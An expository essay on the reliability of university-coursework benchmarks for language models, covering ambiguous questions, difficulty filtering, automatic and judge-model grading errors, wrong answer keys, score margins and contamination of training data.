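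The covariance question would pass all of these filters, because it has one part, needs no proof and has a numerical answer. Big-Math uses another filter that comes closer to testing for a determined answer. For most of its sources, it keeps a problem only if a model has reached the reference answer at least once. If a model reaches that answer independently, this is some evidence that the question's wording leads to it. The evidence is weaker if the model has seen the problem before, or if the reference answer contains a common mistake that the model also makes.

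Liu and colleagues used a model to find faults in questions rather than to reject them. They gave their draft problems to Claude Sonnet 5 and read its responses, which exposed missing assumptions, undefined notation, unspecified conventions and unclear target quantities. The answer to one problem is a matrix that describes how two quantities change as a parameter travels around a loop. They had to specify the path, its direction and the order of the two quantities, because each of these can change the matrix.

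Asking a model directly whether a question has one answer has worked less well. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2026) compared three OpenAI models' verdicts with a physics lecturer's labels on 543 practice problems that a chatbot had written for students at ETH Zurich. The best model agreed with the lecturer 88.6% of the time on whether a numerical problem has exactly one solution, but its average recall over the two classes (the share of each class that it identified correctly) was only 0.50. A judge who approved every problem would get the same figures if 88.6% of the problems had exactly one solution, so raw agreement is a poor measure when most questions are fine. The model was o3-mini on a low reasoning setting, and a current model may do better.

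Human reviewers have had less scrutiny. None of the six teams reports, in its main account of how it selected questions, how often two people working separately agreed that an answer was determined. Three researchers independently rated QuantumBench's questions, but for difficulty and required expertise. Gao and colleagues say their review software made CFE-Bench's annotators more consistent, which is plausible but isn't a measurement of agreement.

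A high agreement figure could still be misleading, because two physicists who learned the same convention may both overlook another. It is more informative to have people solve the question from the edited text alone, especially if they come from different departments.

### Two questions that passed

CFE-Bench includes a problem about a heavy block of mass $M$ that slides at speed $v_0$ towards a small stationary puck of mass $m \ll M$. A wall stands a distance $L$ beyond the puck. All collisions are elastic, so they conserve kinetic energy. The puck bounces back and forth between the wall and the block, faster each time, until it turns the block around. The task is to find the block's minimum distance from the wall "by explicitly analyzing each collision", and the reference answer is $L\sqrt{m/M}$.

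Let $x$ and $y$ be the distances of the block and puck from the wall, and $V$ and $u$ their velocities towards it. The quantity $|xu - yV|$ keeps the same value throughout, including at every collision. At the start the puck is at rest at distance $L$, so this value is $Lv_0$. Now suppose that the block comes to rest at its closest point. The puck then has all the energy, and

$$\tfrac{1}{2}mu^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Mv_0^2, \qquad x|u| = Lv_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = L\sqrt{\frac{m}{M}}$$

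But the block may never come to rest. It can be moving slowly towards the wall before one collision and away from it afterwards. The exact minimum depends on where in the sequence this happens, and lies in the range

$$L\sqrt{\frac{m}{M+m}} \;\le\; x_{\min} \;\le\; L\sqrt{\frac{m}{M}}$$

If the block is 100 times heavier than the puck, the exact minimum distance is about $0.0998L$, and the reference formula gives $0.1L$. The gap grows as the masses become more similar. With a block only three times heavier, which the question's condition rules out, the exact minimum is $0.5L$ and the formula gives $0.577L$.

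The reference answer is therefore correct to leading order in $m/M$, meaning it ignores corrections that become negligible as the puck gets lighter. A model that answered $L\sqrt{m/(M+m)}$ would be correct to the same order, but an algebra program would treat the two formulas as different. The condition $m \ll M$ implies that the solver should approximate, and most physicists would write the simpler formula, but the instruction to analyse each collision suggests an exact treatment. Adding "to leading order in $m/M$" to the question would remove the ambiguity.

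The QuantumBench example is more serious because the two readings give opposite answers. The question asks whether $L_x^2 + L_y^2$ and $L_z$ form a complete set of commuting observables, where $L_x$, $L_y$ and $L_z$ are the components of angular momentum. Two observables form such a set if a state can have definite values of both at once, and each possible pair of values belongs to just one state. Minami and colleagues answer yes. Their experts rated the question easy, but the models they tested averaged 29.2% on it.

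Physicists label states of angular momentum with two numbers, $l$ for the total and $m$ for the component along the $z$-axis. In such a state the observables have the values

$$L_x^2 + L_y^2 = \hbar^2\left[l(l+1) - m^2\right], \qquad L_z = \hbar m$$

where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant. The second value gives $m$, and the first then gives $l$. For a particle that can move only on the surface of a sphere, there is one state for each pair of $l$ and $m$, so the set is complete.

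An electron in a hydrogen atom can also move towards and away from the nucleus. Its lowest two spherical states, 1s and 2s, both have $l = 0$ and $m = 0$, although their energies differ. Measuring the two observables can't distinguish these states, so the set is incomplete for the electron. The published question doesn't specify the space of states. A student would probably know from the lectures whether the class was discussing only angular motion.

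Minami and colleagues attribute the low score to skipped reasoning steps, and the gpt-oss-120b response they print supports this explanation. The model answered that the set is incomplete because two states share a value of $L_x^2 + L_y^2$, although their values of $L_z$ differ. This reasoning is wrong whether or not the radial motion is included. But another model could have answered "no" because of the radial motion and received the same mark, so the 29.2% may reflect both faulty reasoning and a legitimate second reading of the question. Adding "consider only the angular part of the wavefunction" to the question and rerunning the models would show how much each contributed.

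The experts' rating is no evidence that a question has only one reading. A question seems easy to someone who reads it as intended, and that person is also the least likely to notice another reading.

### What the filter removes

The MIT curriculum set shows how much coursework a strict rule would exclude. Zhang and colleagues sorted all 4,550 question parts by the type of answer they require.

| Answer type | Parts | Share |
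|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 1,821 | 40% |
| Expression | 969 | 21% |
| Multiple choice | 710 | 16% |
| Numerical | 634 | 14% |
| Programming | 234 | 5% |
| Image | 182 | 4% |

A designer who accepts only numbers and expressions, as OCWCourses did, would keep at most 1,603 parts, or 35% of the set. Around 200 of those come from three courses for which the researchers had no solutions. Others would have to be dropped for the reasons above, because a numerical answer is not always determined. Accepting multiple choice would raise the maximum to about half the set.

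Keeping only questions with one determined answer removes far more from some courses than from others. Judging by the answer types that Zhang and colleagues list for each course, six of the thirty courses would lose every question, among them Real Analysis, Introduction to Functional Analysis and Algebra I. In Introduction to Topology, 97% of the 144 parts are open-ended, and perhaps three would remain. In Electromagnetic Waves and Applications, about 59% of the parts have a number or expression as their answer. The mathematics questions that remain are mostly calculations, so a high score on them would be little evidence of whether a model can write a proof.

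The filter may also change the difficulty. GPT-3.5 got 42% of the open-ended parts right, compared with 23% of the numerical ones and 21% of those asking for an expression. These figures come from the withdrawn study, in which GPT-4 marked the answers. Open-ended answers leave more room for lenient marking, which may explain some of the difference.

Designers can recover some of this material by changing the form of the answer. Pan and colleagues wrote software that recognises equivalent expressions even when the order of multiplication matters, as it does for quantum operators, so they could set questions that ordinary algebra software would have graded wrongly. Proofs are harder to convert, because even if a question asks for a constant in the last line and so has a determined answer, a model may find the constant without being able to prove the result.

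### Why the hardest questions contain the most defects

Benchmark designers want questions that current models can't answer, and they often find them by running a model and keeping only the questions it gets wrong. This also keeps flawed questions, because a model can't reliably match a wrong reference answer or guess which of two conventions the lecturer had in mind.

Suppose that 50 questions in a pool of 1,000 are defective and that the model never matches their reference answers. It solves 80% of the other 950, leaving 190. The designer keeps 240 questions, of which 50, or about 21%, are defective, although the original share was 5%. In general, if a share $d$ of the pool is defective and the model solves a share $p$ of the sound questions, the defective share among those kept is

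$$\frac{d}{d + (1-d)(1-p)}$$

The share of defective questions grows as models improve. With the same 5% of defects, a model that solves 90% of the sound questions leaves a set in which 34% are defective, and at 95% the share is just over half. These figures assume that the model never matches the recorded answer to a defective question, which is pessimistic because it will sometimes pick the intended reading. If it did so half the time, the 21% in the first example would fall to about 12%, still more than double the original 5%.

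For four of the six benchmarks in the Yale audit, Ansari and colleagues examined the questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. A sample of 100 questions from UGPhysics, which draws on existing undergraduate exercises, contained 22 such questions. The auditors found that 18 were defective, three had correct replies that the grader had rejected, and one was a model error. Across the three benchmarks built from public sources, 148 of 152 cases were not model errors, and most of those 148 were grading errors rather than defective questions. Across all six benchmarks, defective questions or reference answers accounted for 194 of 308 cases.

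The physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions, fared worse than UGPhysics. The model failed 98 of its 202 questions on every attempt, and the auditors judged 86 of those 98 defective. Pan and colleagues describe the collection as crowdsourced, with incentives for hard problems, and one would expect defects to accumulate under those conditions. Its questions are also newly written and more advanced, so the selection for difficulty can't be the only cause of the defects.

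The auditors could see the model's responses, so a fluent solution may have persuaded some of them that a question was flawed. It can also be hard to tell an ambiguous question from a model error. One question asked for the sum of the symmetry factors of some Feynman diagrams. The model correctly found 48, 16 and 128 but added their reciprocals, and the auditors counted this as its error. Physicists sometimes speak of "a symmetry factor of 1/2", so unless the question defined the term, the model may have been using a second convention.

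CMT-Benchmark let its problem writers make questions harder by trying drafts on four models and revising them until the models failed. The writers report that this also helped them remove ambiguities, and a second expert reviewed any problem that none of the available models could solve. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 30% of the final set, and 18 of the 50 problems were not solved by any of the 17 models tested. Pan and colleagues concluded that models had fundamental gaps in physical reasoning.

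Ansari and colleagues later repaired 29 of those 50 problems and excluded one more. GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to tools, averaged 61.0% on the original versions and 87.2% on the corrected set. Better models therefore explain a good part of the rise since 2025, but the corrections alone added 26 percentage points. The repairs involved judgement, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable. Still, more than half the set needed correction, even though the benchmark had an expert panel, a second reviewer for the hardest problems and a written rule requiring a single solution.

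A designer can also filter in the opposite direction, as Big-Math does by dropping problems that its models never solve. This removes many flawed problems but also the hardest valid ones. That is a reasonable choice for training data, where a wrong reference answer teaches the model something false, but a poor one for a test meant to separate the best models.

QFT-Bench's method of repairing the failures keeps the hard problems but takes expert time. GPT-6.1 Sol now answers all 75 problems correctly, and eleven other models score above 95%. Such agreement with the reference answers across different models is evidence that the wording is clear, but scores this high leave almost no room to rank the strongest models.

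## Grading answers automatically and finding errors in the solution key

Even when a question has exactly one right answer, the grading program has to recognise it in whatever form the model writes it. The program can accept a wrong answer (a false positive), which raises the score, or reject a correct one (a false negative), which lowers it. The answer format largely determines which error is more common and also affects what the test measures.

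### Multiple choice

Grading a multiple-choice reply means comparing two letters, so false negatives are rare, but writing the wrong options takes work. Minami and colleagues prepared seven distractors for each QuantumBench question by hand. Some contain simple slips such as sign errors, and others are results that a solver would get by misreading the question or making a mistake partway through the calculation. Without such distractors, the list of options can reveal a solver's mistake. In the capacitor problem, a model that treats the two resistors as if they were in series gets 829 ms. If 829 ms isn't listed, the model can rule out that answer and try again.

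A model that guesses blindly among eight options scores 12.5% on average. Suppose that it knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score $s$, and the correction that recovers $k$, are

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{8}, \qquad k = \frac{8s-1}{7}$$

Correction lowers a score of 80% to 77.1% and a score of 30% to 20%. Minami and colleagues report uncorrected scores, but the correction never changes the models' ranking.

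The formula assumes that a model guesses blindly among all the options, but it can often rule some out. In one QuantumBench question, three quantum bits start in a combination of "all zeros" and "all ones", and the model must say what results are possible when someone measures them in a different way. The starting state is symmetric in the three bits, so the correct answer must be too, and only two of the eight options are. A model that notices this has a 50% chance of being right before it calculates anything. If a model knows 60% of the answers and can narrow every other question to two options, it scores 80%, and the formula estimates that it knows 77.1% of the answers instead of 60%.

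Examiners sometimes deter guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers and letting candidates leave questions blank. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) suggest doing the same with language models, for which exam anxiety isn't a concern. With eight options, deducting one seventh of a mark for each wrong answer means that a blind guess gains nothing on average. If a model answers every question, its total equals the corrected score above. The rule therefore makes a difference only if the model can leave questions blank, in which case the test also measures whether the model can identify questions it is likely to get wrong.

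A model can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Balepur and colleagues explain that models exploit differences in how the right and wrong options are written. The highest known accuracy from options alone is on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which people wrote the correct answers and a model wrote the wrong ones. QuantumBench could have a milder version of this problem, since only its correct answers come from instructor solutions.

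The earlier QuantumBench question about a light source above a mirror shows how the options can give clues to the answer. The options are 0.25, 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 25, 100, 250 and 500 mm. The digits "25" appear in three of them, more often than any others, which suggests that 25 and 250 are the right answer with the decimal point moved. Anyone who also knows that interference fringes are usually narrow would guess 0.25 mm, which is correct.

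One question is little evidence about the other 768. A direct test would be to give models only the options and see whether they score above the 12.5% expected from guessing. With 769 questions, a score above about 15% would be hard to attribute to luck. Minami and colleagues report no such test. Another check is to write pairs of questions with the same options but different answers, because a model that ignores the question can't get both right.

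Even with perfect distractors, a multiple-choice question tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which may be easier than finding it. For example, a model asked for an integral can differentiate each option until one matches the integrand. Balepur and colleagues note that models are inconsistent between the two skills, so a good multiple-choice score is not strong evidence that a model can produce answers itself.

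### Numbers, formulas and programs

A free numerical answer leaves much less to luck. The usual rule accepts a reply $x$ if it is within some fraction $\delta$ of the reference answer $r$:

$$|x - r| \le \delta\,|r|$$

A poorly chosen $\delta$ can make the grader accept wrong answers or reject correct ones. For the capacitor item, a tolerance of 10% would accept 200 ms, which is the answer under a convention that the question rules out. A tolerance of 0.1% would reject 184.2 ms, which is more accurate than the recorded 184 ms. The designer can avoid the second problem by storing the unrounded value and rounding only when comparing.

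Some calculations need a wider tolerance than others. If a solver rounds an exponent from 23.4 to 23, the result falls by a third, although the method is sound. If the reference answer is zero, a percentage tolerance allows no error, so a program that returns 0.000000001 because of rounding would fail. Questions like that need a fixed margin instead.

When an answer is a formula, the grader has to decide whether it is equal to the formula in the solution key. Algebra software typically checks whether their difference simplifies to zero, or substitutes several values for each symbol and compares the results. No program can decide equality for every pair of formulas that combine functions such as sines, exponentials and absolute values, but software can easily handle most coursework answers.

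The more common problem is that two correct answers may not be equal. For example, one method of integrating $\sin x \cos x$ gives $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin^2 x$ and another gives $-\tfrac{1}{2}\cos^2 x$. Both are right, because an indefinite integral is fixed only up to a constant, but they differ by one half, so the software will reject whichever isn't in the key. The grader should differentiate the answer and compare the result with $\sin x \cos x$. Substituting values can also lead a grader to accept a wrong answer. The expressions $x$ and $\sqrt{x^2}$ are equal at every positive number, so a grader that tries only positive numbers will accept one for the other even if $x$ can be negative.

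When an answer is a computer program, the grader can run it on inputs whose correct outputs are known and count how many it gets right. Incorrect programs can pass if the tests are too few or too similar. For example, a program that should return the largest number in a list, but instead returns the last one, will pass every test in which the numbers are in ascending order.

Coursework often also requires a particular method, and a program's output may not show whether it used that method. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) tested nine models on ten homework assignments, with 53 tasks in total, from a second-year McGill University course taught in OCaml. A compiler and an automatic grader checked the answers first. Two teaching assistants then looked for inefficient algorithms, banned functions, and solutions that ignored a required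 technique.

A common requirement of this kind is tail recursion, in which a function calls itself only as its last step, so it doesn't use more memory with each call. A version without tail recursion gives the same outputs on short inputs, so it would pass ordinary tests. GPT-4o, one of the best models in the study, sometimes used techniques that an assignment had explicitly ruled out. To get the highest grade, an answer had to pass all the tests and follow the instructions. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, achieved this on 73.6% of tasks.

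Automatic testing can also be too harsh, because code that doesn't compile gets no marks even if the idea behind it is good. In 7.5% of replies from Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, the fault was an incorrectly formatted comment, a note for human readers that doesn't affect what the program does. Giving these replies no marks is fair if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the code works as delivered, but not if it is meant to measure whether the model understands the algorithm.

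### Judge models

A judge model can grade answers in almost any form, including several intervals or a list of points scattered through a page of working, but it may grade them incorrectly.

Chernyshev and colleagues built a second benchmark, µ-MATH, to measure how often this happens. They chose 271 U-MATH problems whose answers are hard to grade and collected solutions to each from four models, 1,084 in total. They checked which solutions were correct by hand and with software that tests whether expressions are equivalent. Each judge then classified the same solutions as correct or wrong. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines how many of the correct and wrong solutions a judge identifies with how reliable its verdicts are.

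The last column of the table below is calculated from these results. It shows the score each judge would give a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

| Judge | F1 | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Reported score if the true score is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.7 | 77.5% | 84.5% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4 | 70.1% | 85.9% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 75.6 | 77.1% | 74.2% | 57% |
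| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.8 | 62.5% | 89.5% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 74.0 | 80.9% | 66.8% | 62% |

If $p$ is the true share of correct replies, $a$ the share of correct replies that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of wrong ones that it rejects, the reported score is

$$s = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-Math have almost the same F1, but their reported scores are 20 points apart because Claude is a strict grader and Qwen a lenient one. Qwen2.5-Math has the lowest F1 in the table, but its score is the closest to the true 60% because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out at that accuracy. They would not cancel out for a model that is right only 20% of the time, which Qwen2.5-Math would score at 43%.

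Judging errors also make models look more alike. Each point of true accuracy adds only $a + b - 1$ points to the reported score. With GPT-4o as the judge, this is 0.56, so a true difference of ten points between two models appears as 5.6. The effect is smaller on an ordinary benchmark, because µ-MATH deliberately includes answers that are hard to grade.

The judge's instructions considerably affect how well it grades. When Chernyshev and colleagues replaced a general request to think step by step with a list of specific steps, Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 rose from 69.1 to 80.7, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell from 68.2 to 61.0. Judges were also more accurate on Llama's solutions than on Qwen's. This difference is more worrying than random error because it could change how the tested models rank. The researchers found no noticeable tendency for judges to treat their own solutions differently.

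A model's skill at solving problems did not reliably predict its skill at judging answers. Qwen2.5-Math solved 59% of U-MATH's text problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36%, yet they were about equally good judges. An evaluator therefore has to test a model's judging separately, preferably on replies from the same benchmark.

Those results date from January 2025. By July 2025, Chernyshev and colleagues reported a best F1 of 90.1%, and the best score on U-MATH's text problems had risen to 93.1%. When a model solves nearly every problem, most of a judge's mistakes will be rejections of correct answers, and rejecting even a small share of correct answers can account for much of the model's apparent failure rate.

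*JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark based on Japanese financial certification exams, regraded 128 answers from each model with a second judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. No model's overall score changed by more than 1.7 points, and the ranking stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of judge made little difference, although the change in overall score understates disagreement between the judges if some questions don't need a judge. Both judges could also make the same mistakes, so only a comparison with human graders would show whether the verdicts were right.

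### How CFE-Bench grades a reply

A judge can easily make mistakes when grading a long solution, because it may contain several intermediate values, a fluent but mistaken argument, or a final answer halfway down the page. Gao and colleagues tried to avoid these mistakes in CFE-Bench by having the judge compare short values instead of whole solutions.

The process starts before any model sees the question. Annotators list each quantity that the question asks for and record its name, a description, its type and its correct value. The type is numeric, formula or other. For the capacitor item, the record might look like this:

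| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | $t_d$ |
| Description | Time after the switch closes when the voltage reaches 1% of its starting value, in milliseconds |
| Type | Numeric |
| Value | 184 |

A language model extracts the answers from the tested model's reply. It receives the question, the reply, and the names, types and descriptions of the quantities, but not the correct values. If it were given a correct value, such as 184, it might pick that number out of the working and overlook a different final answer. It must return exactly one value for each quantity, in the order listed, and write "null" for any that are missing.

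In the final step, a model compares each extracted value with the correct one. It is instructed to accept equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, check vectors component by component, and ignore the order of items in a set. It isn't given the tested model's solution, so a persuasive argument can't influence it. A question counts as correct only if every value matches. Gao and colleagues also report the share of individual values that are correct, which is typically five to seven points higher.

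The instructions look risky because the extractor must remove units from numerical answers, while the comparison step should accept equivalent units, such as 1 m and 100 cm. If a model answers "0.184 seconds" and the extractor passes on only "0.184", the comparison with 184, the correct value in milliseconds, will probably fail. An answer of "184 seconds", which is wrong by a factor of a thousand, could pass. The description can prevent both errors by specifying the unit, provided that the extractor converts the answer to that unit before removing the unit.

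Gao and colleagues checked this method against expert grading on 305 replies, and did the same for a judge that compared whole solutions. The experts agreed with 98.0% of the verdicts based on extracted values and 89.7% of those based on whole solutions. The numbers of false negatives and the net effects below were calculated from these percentages and the average numbers of false positives.

| | Extracted values | Whole solutions |
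|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| Wrong verdicts | about 6 | about 31 |
| False positives | 1.25 | 20.5 |
| False negatives | about 5 | about 11 |
| Net effect on the score | 1.2 points too low | 3.1 points too high |

False positives and false negatives partly cancel out, so wrong verdicts change the score less than their number would suggest. Comparing whole solutions produces 31 wrong verdicts but shifts the score by fewer than ten questions. The bias still matters when comparing models, because only wrong replies can become false positives, so a lenient judge tends to help weaker models more.

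Grading by extracted values still gives credit for correct answers reached by faulty reasoning. In the CFE-Bench problem about a charged material between two metal plates, the task is to find the current through a wire connecting the plates. The instructor's solution, broken down into eleven steps, shows that two contributions to the current cancel, so the answer is zero. A model might also get zero from the argument that no current can flow because the connected plates are at the same voltage. That argument is wrong, because current can flow through an ideal wire without a voltage across it, but the model would still get full credit.

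### When the reference answer is wrong

A grader that agrees perfectly with experts will still mark correct replies as wrong if the reference answer is mistaken. Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, $a$ the share of sound questions that a model answers correctly, and $m$ the chance that it matches a wrong reference answer. Its expected score is

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,m$$

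A model that always gives the right answer has $a = 1$ and $m = 0$, so it scores $1 - e$. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong, it scores at most 95%. A model that correctly answers 99% of the questions with correct reference answers would score about 94%, and five sixths of its apparent mistakes would come from errors in the key. For a model that scores 50%, the same errors would account for a small share of the apparent mistakes. Errors in the key therefore matter most when evaluators are comparing the best models.

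*Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known audit of such errors. It examines MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with questions that university students collected from free online sources. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject and found errors in more than 9% of them. Adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, the researchers estimate that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. Virology had by far the highest error rate, at 57% of the questions checked. About 30% of the virology questions had a wrong reference answer and 15% were unclear.

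The highest achievable MMLU score is probably somewhat above 93.5%, since a model can often guess what an unclear question means. The virology figure is also less exact than it looks, because annotators didn't always agree on whether a question contained an error. Their agreement in virology was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, compared with 1 in formal logic.

Many of MMLU's errors seem to have arisen when someone copied the questions, so students using the original materials could not have noticed them. The MMLU audit therefore doesn't refute Gao and colleagues' argument that classroom use weeds out errors. For a virology question about the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, the quiz accompanying the original textbook has the correct answer, but MMLU's key gives the answer as sending in American and European army teams. In college chemistry, some questions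 that ran over several lines lost their last option because part of the question had become option A.

Classroom use helps catch errors in the lecturer's version of a problem, but not errors introduced when the problem is adapted for a benchmark. CFE-Bench's annotators checked the solutions after collecting them, which is a better safeguard than the problems' use in class. Even a direct copy needs checking, because the source can contain errors. MMLU's formal logic questions come mostly from a publisher's learning website. One marks $(F \wedge L) \wedge \neg C$ as correct and $F \wedge L \wedge \neg C$ as incorrect, although the two are equivalent. Gema and colleagues couldn't determine where such errors came from.

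Audits of material closer to university coursework have also found many defects. Most of MMLU's machine-learning questions came from exam papers, assignments and online quizzes, and more than 10% of those checked had errors, usually because the question or options were unclear. Ansari and colleagues found 18 defects among 100 UGPhysics questions, but they examined only the questions that the model had failed, so there may be more.

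An example printed in U-MATH shows how such defects can survive expert review. It gives the position of a particle as $s(t) = 2t^3 - 3t^2 - 12t + 8$ and asks when the particle is speeding up. The reference answer is between $t = 0$ and $t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and after $t = 2$. The calculation gives a first interval starting at $t = -1$, but the solution cuts it off at $t = 0$ on the grounds that time cannot be negative. Chernyshev and colleagues call failing to exclude negative times a common error. But the question doesn't say that the motion starts at $t = 0$, and a physicist might reasonably treat $t = 0$ as an arbitrary moment.

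Removing faulty questions can change which model appears best. Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all 100 virology questions in the audit but first on the sound ones. Some of that jump may be luck, since only about 43 sound questions remained, which gives a margin of error of about nine points even for a model that gets 90% right.

Checking every solution by hand takes a lot of work, so evaluators often start with questions where several strong models, preferably from different developers, give the same answer but the key gives a different one. An expert then solves each of these questions, ideally without seeing either answer. If the key is wrong, the evaluators correct it and grade all the models again.

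An invented example shows how much such disagreement is worth. Suppose that 5% of the keys are wrong and that, when this happens, three models agree on the right answer half the time. Suppose also that when the key is right, there is a 2% chance that all three make the same mistake. The probability that the key is wrong, given that the models agree on something else, is then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.05 \times 0.5 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 57\%$$

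The key is more likely wrong than right, but not by enough to correct it without a person's judgement. Models trained on similar data may share mistakes much more often than 2% of the time. If the rate were 10%, the probability that the key is wrong would fall to 21%.

Looking at which models answer a question correctly can also help find errors in the solution key. Balepur and colleagues recommend item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates each model's skill, each question's difficulty, and how well each question separates strong models from weak ones. If weak models tend to get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the reference answer is worth checking. The share of models that answer correctly doesn't show this pattern, because it is the same whether the only correct answer came from the best model or the worst.

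U-MATH used a simple version of this idea before publication. Five small models attempted the problems, and experts gave extra checks to the problems with low success rates. The same rates determined which problems were hard enough to include, so the extra checks covered the problems among which defects were most likely to accumulate.

All these methods miss wrong answers that the models share with the key. Gema and colleagues found that models did about as well on faulty questions in professional law and formal logic as on sound ones, or better, and suggested memorisation as a possible reason. Checking only the answers marked wrong also biases the result, because corrections can then raise a model's score but never lower it. A fair audit should include a random sample of the answers marked correct.

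### Reading CFE-Bench's scores

Gao and colleagues published the first CFE-Bench results in February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 268 correct answers out of 449 (59.7%), followed by the smaller Gemini 3 Flash with 249 (55.5%). The best model with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5, had 213 (47.4%).

Another 449 problems of the same kind would have given somewhat different scores. For a score $s$ on $n$ independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

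$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}} = \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.597 \times 0.403}{449}} \approx \pm 4.5 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error would be larger if a model tended to solve or fail problems from the same course together. It also covers only random variation in which questions were selected. Adding more questions would not average out the effects of wrong reference answers and biased grading.

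The two Gemini models' scores are 4.2 points apart. Because both models answered the same questions, whether chance could explain that gap depends on how many questions only one of them solved. If Pro alone solved 40 and Flash alone solved 21, the gap of 19 would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the numbers were 70 and 51, chance could easily explain the same gap. The dividing line is a total of about 94 questions that only one model solved. Qwen3.5 solved 55 fewer questions than the leader, a gap that is much harder to attribute to chance.

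Small differences further down the ranking are less meaningful. On the 305 text problems, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 53% and GPT-5.2 scored 51%, a difference of about six questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 65%, well above both.

Wrong reference answers could account for a noticeable part of the 40 points Gemini 3.1 Pro lost on CFE-Bench, though probably not most of them. If 5% of the benchmark's keys were wrong and models never matched them, Gemini would have solved about 63% of the problems with correct keys. If 18% were wrong, the minimum rate of defects found in the UGPhysics sample, it would have solved about 73%. CFE-Bench had much more expert checking than most benchmarks, so the 5% figure is more plausible.

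To find out what else went wrong, Gao and colleagues studied problems that Gemini 3 Flash had failed. They divided each instructor solution into short steps, about eleven on average, then gave the model the correct results of the earlier steps and asked it to do the next one. It usually got 80% to 90% of the steps right. That is consistent with its failures on whole problems, because the chance of an error grows with the number of steps. If each of eleven steps has a 90% chance of success and any error makes the final answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is $0.9^{11}$, or about 31%.

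The researchers also found that giving the model intermediate answers helped more than giving it only the list of steps. They concluded that its main difficulty is getting correct intermediate results and carrying them forward. This is probably right for many problems, but an intermediate answer can also show which convention the instructor used. On an ambiguous problem, the model might improve simply because the intermediate answer clarifies the question.

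The models were also limited to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. If a model reached the limit before giving its final answer, the extractor would find nothing and the question would count as wrong. This would most affect questions that need long derivations. The scores therefore measure what the models could do within that limit, and rerunning the failed questions with a higher limit would show how much the original one lowered the scores.

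There appear to be no published CFE-Bench scores for the leading models at the end of 2026. Since several recent models correctly answer more than 95% of QFT-Bench's quantum field theory problems, they would probably score well above 60% on CFE-Bench. If so, the remaining errors in its reference answers would matter far more than they did in February.

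## How course materials get into training data

A high score on a coursework benchmark may also mean that the model trained on the same problems. Developers gather text in bulk that includes course materials, though they rarely seek out a particular exam. These materials may be the original files or copies that people or programs have rewritten. The effect on the score depends on whether the training data contained the question alone, the answer alone, both together, or a near-duplicate, which poses essentially the same problem with different wording, numbers or language.

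### Where the copies come from

Most pretraining text comes from web crawls, which automatically collect public web pages. Much of a crawl is junk, so developers filter it, and a filter for educational text will tend to keep course pages. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu (2024) contains pages that a classifier rated as educational. The classifier was trained on a language model's ratings, which emphasised school-level material, so it is more likely to keep a page about fractions than a problem sheet on quantum field theory. FineMath, also from Hugging Face, contains pages selected for explaining mathematics or solving problems step by step. Neither dataset targets or excludes university courses. Both include each page's web address, so a benchmark designer can check whether they contain a particular course page.

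Most university problem sheets are PDF files, which older web collections largely left out. FinePDFs, which Hugging Face released in 2025, consists entirely of PDFs from web crawls. It is a general collection, but it probably contains many lecture notes, exams and solution sheets, since these are common kinds of PDF. Developers still use its educational subset. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's October report on two of its models, lists 1,438 long documents from that subset in its translation data.

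Problems also spread to homework-help sites, forums and solution write-ups, often with answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes a web search for 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained at least 30% of the question's eight-word sequences and the exact text of the right answer. This happened for four of the nine questions in electrical engineering and three of the nine in college physics. These samples are tiny, and a short answer such as "2" can appear on a page by chance. But the search covered only snippets of a few pages, so it will have missed some copies.

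Students also paste assignments into chatbots. Yandex received enough of these to build a test of university mathematics from its users' queries, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Because some queries might have come from textbooks or exams, Yandex's developers searched the training data for the same questions and removed the matches. A company that trains on its users' conversations could collect coursework this way without crawling a course page.

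Some fine-tuning sets consist mainly of university material. SCP-116K (2025) has about 116,000 science problems and solutions, which a program extracted from university-level documents and matched to each other. MegaScience (2025) includes about 650,000 questions with reference answers from university textbooks. Fine-tuning sets can also contain many benchmark questions. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists how many examples the developers removed from each set for matching a benchmark. One multilingual set lost 60,367 of its 346,751 examples, or 17.4%, while most of the others lost less than 1%.

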